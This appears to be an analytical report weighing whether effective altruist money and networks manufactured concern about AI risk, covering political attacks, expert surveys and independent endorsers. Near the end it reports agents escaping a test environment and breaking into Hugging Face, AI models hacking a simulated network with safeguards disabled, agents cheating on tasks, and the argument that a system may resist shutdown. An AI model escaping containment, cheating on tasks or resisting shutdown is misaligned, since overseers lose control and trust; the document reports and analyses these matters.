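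If the report is right, Coxon misled people, and they have reason to be annoyed. But someone whose posts have had more than 100 million views in a day needs help with interviews, and hiring a firm at that point doesn't show that anyone planned the resignation. The more serious allegation is that DEY. had booked Nate Soares, who runs Yudkowsky's institute, for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. That would mean the firm knew about the announcement in advance. Pirate Wires attributed this allegation to a single unnamed source.

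Ben Goertzel, a cosmist and long-standing critic of Yudkowsky's institute, gave the most detailed account of Coxon's past in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He wrote that he had accepted the story until his son looked into it. In 2021, before Coxon worked on large language models, he was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 he reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Goertzel took the figure from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings, and admitted that it was "online gossip at this point" because the records no longer seemed to be public.

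Goertzel concluded that Coxon was a doomer who had made up his mind before he joined the companies. For years, the careers group 80,000 Hours had told young people who wanted to have an impact to take jobs at the leading AI labs and change them from within. Coxon had also told Time that he wanted to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of rapid AI progress. Goertzel granted that Coxon's fear seemed "heartfelt" and that changing companies from inside wasn't a stupid idea.

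If Coxon was already worried in 2022, his alarm is not simply a reaction to what he saw in the labs, and he is a weaker witness than a programmer with no previous opinion would be. The evidence that he was already worried is thin. A fellowship at a college that took some effective altruist money is very weak evidence of a fellow's opinions, though a scholarship for people who want to improve the long-term future is stronger evidence. His past has no bearing on whether Hubinger, who was in a position to know, was right to agree with him.

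The movement's skill at publicity doesn't easily explain the size of the audience either. paddo calculates that Coxon's thread, with 169 million views by 13 September, had drawn 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. (X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so the number of readers was much smaller.) Leike had jointly led OpenAI's alignment team and was much better known than Coxon when he left in May 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to products, so he should have been easier to promote. But by September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and many more people were using AI. One comparison can't settle this, because luck plays a large part in what spreads online, but it suggests that the public had changed more than the movement's skill at publicity.

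### Washington turns on effective altruism

The Trump administration responded by attacking the movement. In mid-September the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous", as Nolan and Forlini reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" used to "strong arm" the military. He was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused earlier in the year to drop its limits on military use of its model Claude. That dispute had little to do with extinction. President Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

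That month a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. *Scoop*, an Axios report on the memo (Curi and Caputo, 2026), quotes its complaint that effective altruism puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo described the Amodei siblings and Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, as "The Anthropic knot". Anthropic's leaders say they are not effective altruists. Their friends, marriages and early investors were bound to make people doubt that, but the memo overstated the connection by placing Dario Amodei at the foundation of a movement that two philosophers had started in Oxford.

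Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, offers a more developed theory in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). It argues that AI safety is becoming what the fight against disinformation used to be. In its account, a politically one-sided class of experts claims to care only about safety and uses friends in government, industry and the press to become overseers. Its chief example is METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, because proposed federal regulations would place outside evaluators like METR inside the leading companies. The foundation objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the US government.

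Foundation for Freedom Online reasonably asks who would choose the evaluators and who could dismiss them, though an evaluator's opinions on immigration don't affect whether its tests are accurate. The movement's politics make the question more pressing for conservatives, since 70% of effective altruists leaned left in a 2024 survey that Nolan and Forlini cite.

Nolan and Forlini think the attacks were meant to discredit a much wider anxiety before it led to legislation. The administration feared losing ground to China and feared that a slowdown would hurt a stock market that AI shares had lifted. These motives don't make the criticisms wrong, and the same goes for Anthropic's motives and its warnings.

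Many people on the right didn't join in. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene and the Texas state senator Angela Paxton both objected when Congress considered blocking state AI laws in 2025. Some conservatives attribute even this opposition to the movement's influence. In *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, a writer named Schachtel says that members of the Center for AI Safety set up a group called Humans First as a sort of Trojan horse, to make the issue acceptable to conservatives. Perhaps they did, but Greene's stated objection was that Congress was violating states' rights, an objection conservatives have long made to other laws.

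### Two investigations that follow the ties

Wang (2026) made the strongest claim of coordination in *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. Wang alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government slowdown of AI. Wang's account starts on 21 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental agents had escaped their test environment. Two days later, a Democratic and a Republican congressman, who had both received donations linked to Anthropic, each introduced a bill. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the government to slow the automation of AI research.

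Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and Wang traced their staff and donors to effective altruism. Guidelight's Page Hedley has a long history with the movement, including an Effective Altruism Forum account since 2015, a talk at the movement's conference in 2016, and a directorship at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. The $17.9 million that Longview received from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund is less clearly relevant, since the fund had collapsed more than a year before Hedley became a director.

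The case against Hedley's colleague Steven Adler is weaker. In April, Adler gave money to a political committee that gets most of its funding from Anthropic, through Public First, which at least suggests shared aims. Wang also cites Adler's time at the Roots of Progress Institute, "founded by fellow effective altruist Jason Crawford". But Crawford is known for championing technological progress, and in 2021 he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum to ask what exactly he and its members disagreed about.

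These facts show that people who knew one another and agreed about AI were ready to act when something happened. They published a letter within a week, so they may well have started on it earlier. Showing a "premeditated effort" would require a plan, a message or an instruction from before July. No effective altruist arranged the event that embarrassed OpenAI and made the letter newsworthy.

The same method works on the Stanford Review, which Peter Thiel founded and Sacks once edited. A reader could link its article to Sacks, the administration's best-known opponent of AI regulation, or to Thiel, the first large donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Neither connection explains why two students wrote the article.

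A month earlier, Johnston (2026) had investigated the other side in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, written for the newsletter Model Republic. Johnston was not neutral either, since he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and find dozens of accounts attacking AI safety. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine had existed before Coxon resigned, and all rose sharply straight afterwards.

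Johnston found that much of the activity came from an overlapping network of accounts tied to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and the group Innovation Council Action. He acknowledged that commentators with no known industry ties had also posted heavily, including a few on the left who dismissed the fears as industry hype.

He chose the accounts because they were making the attacks, so we can't tell from his sample what share of all such criticism came from people with industry ties. He also had no comparison group. Supporters of AI safety must have posted much more after 8 September too, and we would expect a sudden rise on both sides when a story is in the news, whether or not anybody coordinates it. X is also a poor guide to what people think elsewhere.

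Later reporting strengthened the part about Innovation Council Action. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found a Utah company filing that named three directors. Two were senior executives at Craft Ventures, which Sacks founded, and the third appeared to be a fundraiser close to Vice President JD Vance. Craft said it was not involved and that its employees could sit on boards in a personal capacity. The Midas Project has also gathered evidence that paid influencers spread some of the group's videos. Payment for particular posts would be better evidence of a campaign than shared directors are.

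Still, Innovation Council Action is a weak political operation. It pledged $100 million for the 2026 elections, but Hashim found no sign that it had spent any of the money. Its political committee dissolved without raising a dollar. Transformer, which published the report, is close to the safety movement, but anyone can check the public election filings.

### What each side says

The right makes two different accusations, and they need separate columns.

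| | Left | Right: capture | Right: sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main critics | Gebru, Torres, Bender, Hanna | Andreessen, Sacks | Hegseth, Michael, Foundation for Freedom Online |
| Who benefits | AI companies and their rich backers | Leading companies, above all Anthropic | Left-wing activists, and China if America slows down |
| What the movement wants | A posthuman future that technologists design | Rules that shut out competitors | Power over the industry and the military's use of AI |
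| Evidence | Philosophers' writings, grants, shareholdings | Anthropic's support for state laws | Members' politics, careers and friendships |
| Policy | Laws against present harms, and public control | Few new rules | No slowdown, and no evaluators from the movement |

The left's case is strongest when it doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. The executive summary of the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, which doesn't discuss effective altruism, argues that the public should reject the future the industry calls inevitable, whether or not the technology works. On this view, a debate between executives who promise paradise and executives who warn of extinction leaves out most people, who may want neither the product nor the companies that sell it. Even someone who fully believes the extinction warnings can accept this argument.

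The right's best argument is also about power, and it doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest. A small network with unusual moral views and one dominant funder has people in the companies, in the organisations that test their products and in congressional offices. If Congress makes outside testing compulsory, this network will supply many of the testers, and voters can't remove them.

Both sides cite Moskovitz's money, the Amodei family's connections and Bankman-Fried's fraud. The memo's line about "future hypothetical people" also closely resembles Torres's main objection to longtermism. But critics on the left object that the movement has turned away from the world's poor and toward the far future, while the memo's objection is that it cares too much about foreigners.

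Critics on the left and right sometimes reach the same conclusion. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, a student article that uses the TESCREAL account, suggests that effective altruists support a regulator to get "a seat at the table", and that regulation might eliminate small and open models. These claims resemble Sacks's. Mathur also quotes Jaan Tallinn, who owns a stake in Anthropic, as saying he invests "because I'm terrified AI will kill us all", and is inclined to believe him.

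### Service or sabotage?

The sharpest contradiction is therefore between two critics on the right. Sacks describes a shrewd company that uses fear to make money, while Hegseth describes zealots who would rather fight the Pentagon than sell it what it wants.

The two criticisms are partly compatible because regulation affects companies differently. If the government capped the size of training runs for two years, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, and a start-up hoping to overtake Anthropic would be stuck. Anthropic would have to delay its next model but would stay near the front. The cap would hurt the industry as a whole but protect some of its leaders, so Andreessen and Hegseth could both be partly right about its effects.

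Critics on the left and the right can't both be right about the movement's purpose. They cite the same grants, marriages and shared houses, which would look the same if the movement were a front for Anthropic, a plot against American industry or a group of worried friends. Telling these explanations apart requires looking at cases where the movement's aims conflict with the companies' interests.

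In one such case, Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. If Pirate Wires is right that the movement's own publicists promoted him, they were damaging the company they supposedly serve. The sabotage theory, in turn, is hard to reconcile with the early years, when the movement's donors backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. People who wanted to cripple American AI would be unlikely to help start two of its leading companies.

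"The movement" probably contains people who want different things. Goertzel distinguishes those who want to slow down and fund alignment research from a more hardline wing, including Yudkowsky's institute, that wants to stop work on AI indefinitely. The capture theory fits the first group better, since Anthropic can accept its demands, while the sabotage theory fits the second, which openly wants to shut down the companies' main project. Critics who treat the two groups as one can find a quotation or a grant to support either charge.

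The administration's conduct is also evidence against the idea that alarm about AI depends on the movement's influence over officials. By mid-October, a new federal task force on AI had met for the first time and commissioned a report on the risks, including the risk of losing control of models, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. It put Emil Michael, who had called effective altruism dangerous a month earlier, in charge of setting up a system for reporting AI incidents.

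## Who took AI risk seriously without ties to the movement or its money?

If donors, recruiters and companies produced most of the concern about AI, few people without ties to them should have come to share it. Testing this requires a rule for what counts as a tie, set before looking at any names. Otherwise, a determined investigator could find a link to discredit almost anyone.

Four facts about a person matter:

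- Funding: whether the movement's donors had paid the person or their laboratory.
- Employment: whether the person's job depended on the danger being real, or on AI seeming powerful.
- Community: whether the person belonged to rationalist or effective altruist circles, or helped to run one of their organisations.
- Date: when the person first gave a public warning, and how much of the movement existed by then.

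This section counts people as independent endorsers if they had no tie to the movement through money, work or community when they first warned about AI risk. Their first warning still counts if they formed ties afterwards, but their later statements are weaker evidence. Having read Bostrom doesn't count as a tie, because that would exclude everyone who had considered the argument.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

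Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, spoke about the danger twice in 1951. In a lecture in Manchester he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". On BBC radio he called the danger remote, but said that if it came at all it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

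Norbert Wiener's 1960 essay is closer to the modern worry. Wiener compared clever machines to the magic in old stories, which gives people exactly what they asked for. He argued that if we can't step in quickly enough to stop a machine, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want. Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* also quotes Wiener's view that such machines "transcend some of the limitations of their designers". Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a program that learned to play draughts, replied in Science that year that a machine has no will and can do only what people have put into it. Marc Andreessen made much the same argument in 2023.

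In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could then do the same. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He was hopeful at the time and thought humanity's survival depended on building one early. The writer James Barrat later reported that in notes from 1998 Good changed "survival" to "extinction".

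Turing, Wiener and Good warned about AI when there was no movement to join and no donor to please. Good had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, so the three warnings were not fully independent. They also had little effect, and for more than thirty years after Good's paper nobody built a research field around the problem. Their examples show that people can come to take AI risk seriously without the movement, but not whether the issue could have reached presidents and parliaments without one.

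### Stuart Russell

Russell, a professor at Berkeley, asked in the 1995 first edition of his AI textbook what would happen if the field succeeded. In 2013 he told an audience at a London art gallery that the arrival of superintelligent AI would be the biggest event in humanity's future. The next year he, Stephen Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a newspaper article about the danger, and he set out his argument on the website Edge.

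AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reproduces the argument, which has three steps. A machine's goals may not match human values, which are very hard to specify. Any sufficiently capable system will try to keep running and to acquire resources, because these help with its task. And a system that optimises for only some of the things people care about will often push the others to extremes. For instance, if a factory manager tells a machine to maximise output but doesn't tell it to protect the river, the machine may well dump waste there. Russell compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, as Wiener had.

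When Russell began warning about AI risk, he had a secure job and a famous textbook, and no movement donor was paying for his work. His independence from the movement's community is less clear. The 2009 edition of his textbook discussed Yudkowsky's ideas. When Russell and Tegmark wrote their article, Tegmark was setting up the Future of Life Institute with Jaan Tallinn and others, and Russell became one of the institute's advisers.

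Russell received this funding after he had voiced his concerns in 2014. In 2015 he received one of the research grants funded by Elon Musk's gift to the institute. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million in 2016 to launch his Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and about $11.4 million more in 2021. Critics can accurately describe Russell as a grantee now, but the grants don't explain how he came to hold his view. His statements from 2014 are therefore better evidence of concern independent of that money than his later ones.

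### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how doing so affected the company. He no longer believed, as he once had, that AI more intelligent than people was thirty to fifty years away or more.

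He gave two main reasons. The first was that large language models had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain but held far more knowledge than any one person, which suggested to him that their method of learning might be better than the brain's. The second was that identical copies of a model can share what they learn. A thousand copies can each train on different data and then combine the changes to their connections, so that every copy gains what all of them learned. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so a physicist needs years to teach a student. He was also struck that one of Google's models could explain why a joke was funny.

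Hinton was already concerned about AI before 2023. In 2015 a New Yorker reporter heard him tell Bostrom that he was "in the camp that is hopeless", because he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. At the time he thought advanced AI would arrive no sooner than 2070. So he already knew the argument and its best-known proponent, and in 2023 he changed his timetable. He has no known funding from the movement. He had made a good deal of money from AI, but he left Google to criticise the technology, so he was probably not trying to promote it.

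Bengio gave a similar account. Before ChatGPT, he thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. After using it for a few months, he shortened his estimate to between five and twenty years. He signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in March 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal from researchers at MIRI, quotes his 2023 estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic".

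Bengio did, however, have ties to the movement's money. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million to the Montreal institute he led, for AI safety research by him and his colleagues. Critics rarely mention the grant, perhaps because it does little to support their case. Bengio continued to think the danger was distant for more than five years afterward, then changed his mind within months of using ChatGPT. His ties became much closer in 2025, when he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that designs safer AI, with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute.

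### Eight signatures

The Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy funded, collected the signatures for the extinction statement of May 2023. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center kept it short so that people who disagreed about almost everything else could sign. This made signing easy, but a signature doesn't show how likely the signatory thinks extinction is.

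The table applies the criteria to eight well-known academic signatories, with their ties as they stood when the statement came out.

| Signatory | Field | Movement money | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Neural networks | None known | Acquainted with Bostrom; at Google until that month |
| Yoshua Bengio | Neural networks | Grant to his institute, 2017 | Signed the pause letter |
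| Stuart Russell | AI | About $17 million to his centre | Adviser to the Future of Life Institute |
| Dawn Song | Computer security | Grant for work on attacks against AI models | Supervised the doctorate of the center's director, Dan Hendrycks |
| Andrew Barto | Reinforcement learning | None known | None known |
| Martin Hellman | Cryptography | None known | None known |
| Alan Robock | Climate science | About $3 million for research on nuclear war | Award from the Future of Life Institute, 2022 |
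| Laurence Tribe | Constitutional law | None known | None known |

Four of the eight (Hinton, Barto, Hellman and Tribe) have no known movement money, and of those only Hinton and Barto are experts on AI. But funding is a crude test of independence. Robock fails it because Open Philanthropy paid for his work on nuclear winter, yet he had been studying that subject since the 1980s, and it is hard to believe that the grant made him fear AI. Tribe is wholly independent, but his expertise is in law.

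These are prominent names and not a random sample, so the proportion can't be generalized to the hundreds of others who signed. But the table does show that the signatories weren't all grantees and executives. Barto helped to invent reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by reward, and had retired years earlier. People who know the technology well evidently still disagree, since his former student Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with him, thinks people should prepare to be succeeded by AI and not try to prevent it.

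### The surveys, wave by wave

Organisers choose whom to ask for a signature, so lists of signatories can't show what a profession thinks. Surveys can do better, though the first well-known one had a similar weakness. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, including people who attended conferences on AGI. Their letter to leading researchers said that the results would be used in Bostrom's forthcoming *Superintelligence*. Walsh (2017) objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the 100 most cited authors in AI. Those 29 put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8% on average, compared with 18% for all respondents.

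Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, conducted a rival poll of fellows of the main American AI society in 2016. Of the 80 who answered, none expected superintelligence within ten years, and a quarter said it would never come. He published the results under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. But he had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, so the poll didn't measure whether the fellows considered it a threat.

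Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a small Berkeley research group with ties to MIRI, runs the longest series of surveys. Her team emails researchers who recently published at leading machine-learning venues, either all those it can find or a random half of them. It asks them to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

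| Year | Replies | Response rate | Median for "extremely bad" | Mean | Movement funders or hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 9% | Future of Humanity Institute, Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 14% | Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 9% | Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund |

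The first row comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), except for the mean, which comes from AI Impacts. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) lists the funders of the later waves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly gives away Tallinn's money. FTX's Future Fund also encouraged the 2022 wave but went bankrupt before paying for it.

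In the two later waves the team also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The preprint of the 2023 results (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers to three versions of the question, each put to different people. The median probability was 5% for such an outcome from "future AI advances", 5% for the same outcome within 100 years, and 10% for such an outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The last figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Random variation between the groups might explain a little of the difference, but it probably arose mostly because describing how a disaster would happen makes it easier to imagine.

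In March 2023 an essay in The New York Times reported that half of more than 700 researchers gave AI a 10% or greater chance of causing extinction or something similar. The figure came from a question about losing control of AI, which 162 people had answered. The main problem is that the essay quoted the most alarming of the available questions and didn't tell readers that another wording had halved the median. The small number of answers matters less, because the survey team had chosen those people at random and the margin of error is about eight points.

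The survey waves fit the critics' accounts badly in two ways. The median estimate for the worst outcome was already 5% in the spring of 2016, before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out and before most of the money described earlier had arrived. It also stayed at 5% while public alarm rose. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at everything moved thirteen years closer, yet their mean estimate for the worst outcome fell from 14% to 9%. These figures don't show that the campaigns of 2023 persuaded a great many AI researchers.

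The researchers did come to see the problem as more important. In 2016, 39% thought that Russell's argument pointed to an important problem or one of the most important in the field. In 2023, 54% gave equivalent answers. Even then, only 31% thought it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

### Did the worried answer more often?

About 85% of the people Grace's team wrote to in 2023 didn't reply. Among those who did, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If none of the people who didn't reply would have given that high a chance, the share among everyone contacted would be about 9%. Nobody thinks the bias is that large, but with so few replies, we can't rule out a smaller one.

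Who chooses to answer a survey can greatly affect its results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers people gave before a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI. Their median answer to a question adapted from Grace's researcher survey was in the 40 to 60% range. If many people like them had answered that survey, its results would be an unreliable guide to researchers' views.

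Grace's best reply is in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The survey invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but no danger, and almost everyone who began the survey finished it. The team also looked separately at people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and worry about AI is very unlikely to have drawn them to the survey. Only about a tenth of respondents said they were particularly interested in the subject. The participants who agreed to be named include Bengio, Hendrycks and a few others who work on AI safety, but they are a handful among hundreds.

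This largely answers the charge that activists produced the 5%, but it doesn't address the lower response rate among busy senior researchers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. Seniority made a modest difference to the answers. Of those with twenty years or more in their field, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

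Several of the people invited to take the survey disliked its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the American AI society, told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he had declined because so many of the questions were "asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected to having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. That criticism is fair for the question about long-run outcomes, but the questions about extinction don't make that assumption, and their medians were similar. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey did not specify how AI was supposed to kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, pointed out that the survey team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

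The most damaging evidence comes from another study, in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower if they first saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that only one study has found this, and that researchers who had thought about AI risk for longer gave slightly higher numbers. Even so, the 5% is better read as a sign that respondents couldn't rule out the risk than as a measurement of it.

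Grace says that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please funders, and that much of it went on paying participants $50 each to reduce bias. Her argument would be stronger if somebody without movement money had repeated the survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) came closest. It was funded by Open Philanthropy and another movement fund, but also by a US defence programme, a Canadian research institute and the OECD. Researchers who were asked a similar question for it in 2019 gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome.

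### What worries researchers most

The largest survey comes from outside the movement. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 replies in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Respondents wrote in their own words what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3% wrote about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Most respondents (87%) thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks. The team concluded that researchers see AI as a much more normal technology than the public debate suggests.

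Their response rate was lower than Grace's. They report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the replies they used came from 4.3% of the people they emailed. They also split related worries into separate categories, which keeps the 3% small. Another 4% wrote about alignment and control, 2% about advanced AI, 1.6% about unspecified safety and 1% about people losing power to machines. If nobody fell into two of these groups, about 12% were worried about something close to AI risk, slightly more than named any other single topic.

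The 3% and Grace's 5% don't conflict. Someone who sees a 5% chance that AI will ruin humanity, and is nearly certain that it will flood elections with fake videos, may well name the videos as the main concern. In Grace's 2023 survey, 86% thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. Both surveys contradict the MIRI researchers' proposal, where they claim a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. Most researchers consider the danger possible, but few see it as the main problem.

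AI researchers may have become more supportive of slowing AI development since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In Grace's 2023 survey, about 35% said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said the same of faster progress. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but wording alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

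Researchers have also predicted their own field poorly. In 2023 they gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27. AI had done both by November 2026. This is a reason to distrust their 5% estimate too, though it doesn't show whether it is too high or too low.

### Journals and governments

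Academic publishing gives concern about AI risk less support than the number of "AI safety" papers suggests. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that much of the work deals with faults in present systems. Many of the papers try to make models robust against deliberately misleading inputs or to understand how models reach their answers. They argue that tying safety to extinction could drive away researchers who want safer systems but don't expect that outcome.

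Some scientists did endorse concerns about AI risk in leading journals. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in May 2024, had 25 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Like the signatories of the 2023 statement, they included both outsiders and people close to the movement. One of them, Jan Brauner, also worked on Grace's survey.

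The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, drew on a wider range of institutions. Bengio and colleagues thank reviewers from the Royal Society, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla, IBM and Meta, as well as from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of effective altruist circles in Oxford. Reviewing a report doesn't mean agreeing with it, but the list shows that by 2026 institutions with no stake in the movement considered loss of control a proper subject for scientific review.

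### The experts who disagree

Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, puts the chance of catastrophe below 0.01%, while Hinton puts it at 10 to 20%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Hinton's estimate is at least a thousand times higher, although both men know the same mathematics.

LeCun argues that people want power because they evolved as social animals, not because they are intelligent, and that nobody needs to build that drive into a machine. He also thinks that language models can't plan or understand the physical world well enough to be dangerous, and that engineers will make later designs safe step by step, as they did with jet engines. Russell replies to the first point that a machine doesn't need to want power for its own sake. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.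 The jet engine argument is better, but it depends on surviving the early failures and learning from them, which people worried about AI doubt will happen.

Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he didn't worry about killer AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Many other experts agree at least that the danger isn't close. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey of 475 members of the American AI society, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

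The tests of independence apply to these people too. LeCun and Ng would fail the employment test. LeCun worked for Meta for twelve years and then founded his own AI company, while Ng worked for Baidu when he made the remark about Mars and now invests in AI start-ups. Dietterich works at a university and would do better. So would Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, university computer scientists who argue that AI is a normal technology. A critic who discounts Russell because of his grants should also discount LeCun because of his salary, which would leave independent people on both sides.

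Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the argument, though not in the case of LeCun, who has heard it many times. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. This is the idea in Russell's second step that almost any goal gives a system reasons to seek resources and avoid being shut down. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. Field suggests that unfamiliarity makes experts less worried, but it is just as plausible that being less worried keeps them unfamiliar, since people who find a subject silly don't read about it.

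### The public

Few ordinary people have ever met an effective altruist, but many have worried about AI risk. In 2015, when the movement's budget for AI was still small, 44% of Americans told Monmouth University pollsters they were worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out and before either of that year's open letters, the figure was 55%.

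In Politico's September 2026 poll, which Nolan and Forlini cite, 63% of respondents were worried. In a CBS News poll that month, *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and were hopeful about what it could do for science.

These polls used different questions, so the rise from 44% to 63% can't be read as a trend. The 2015 figure counts most against the critics' account, because it shows that a large minority was already worried before the largest grants, the campus clubs and the fellows in Congress. Musk and Hawking had made news with their warnings the year before, and films about murderous machines had been popular for decades, so public worry is weak evidence that the danger is real. But politicians who took up the subject in 2023 were responding to voters as well as lobbyists.

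### What AI systems can do now

Some of these arguments can now be tested on AI models. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The institute reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The conditions favoured the models, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than intended.

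The models were following the testers' instructions, so the result is evidence about ability, not disobedience. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security start-up Gray Swan, comes closer to measuring disobedience. It records how often AI agents cheat on their tasks across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

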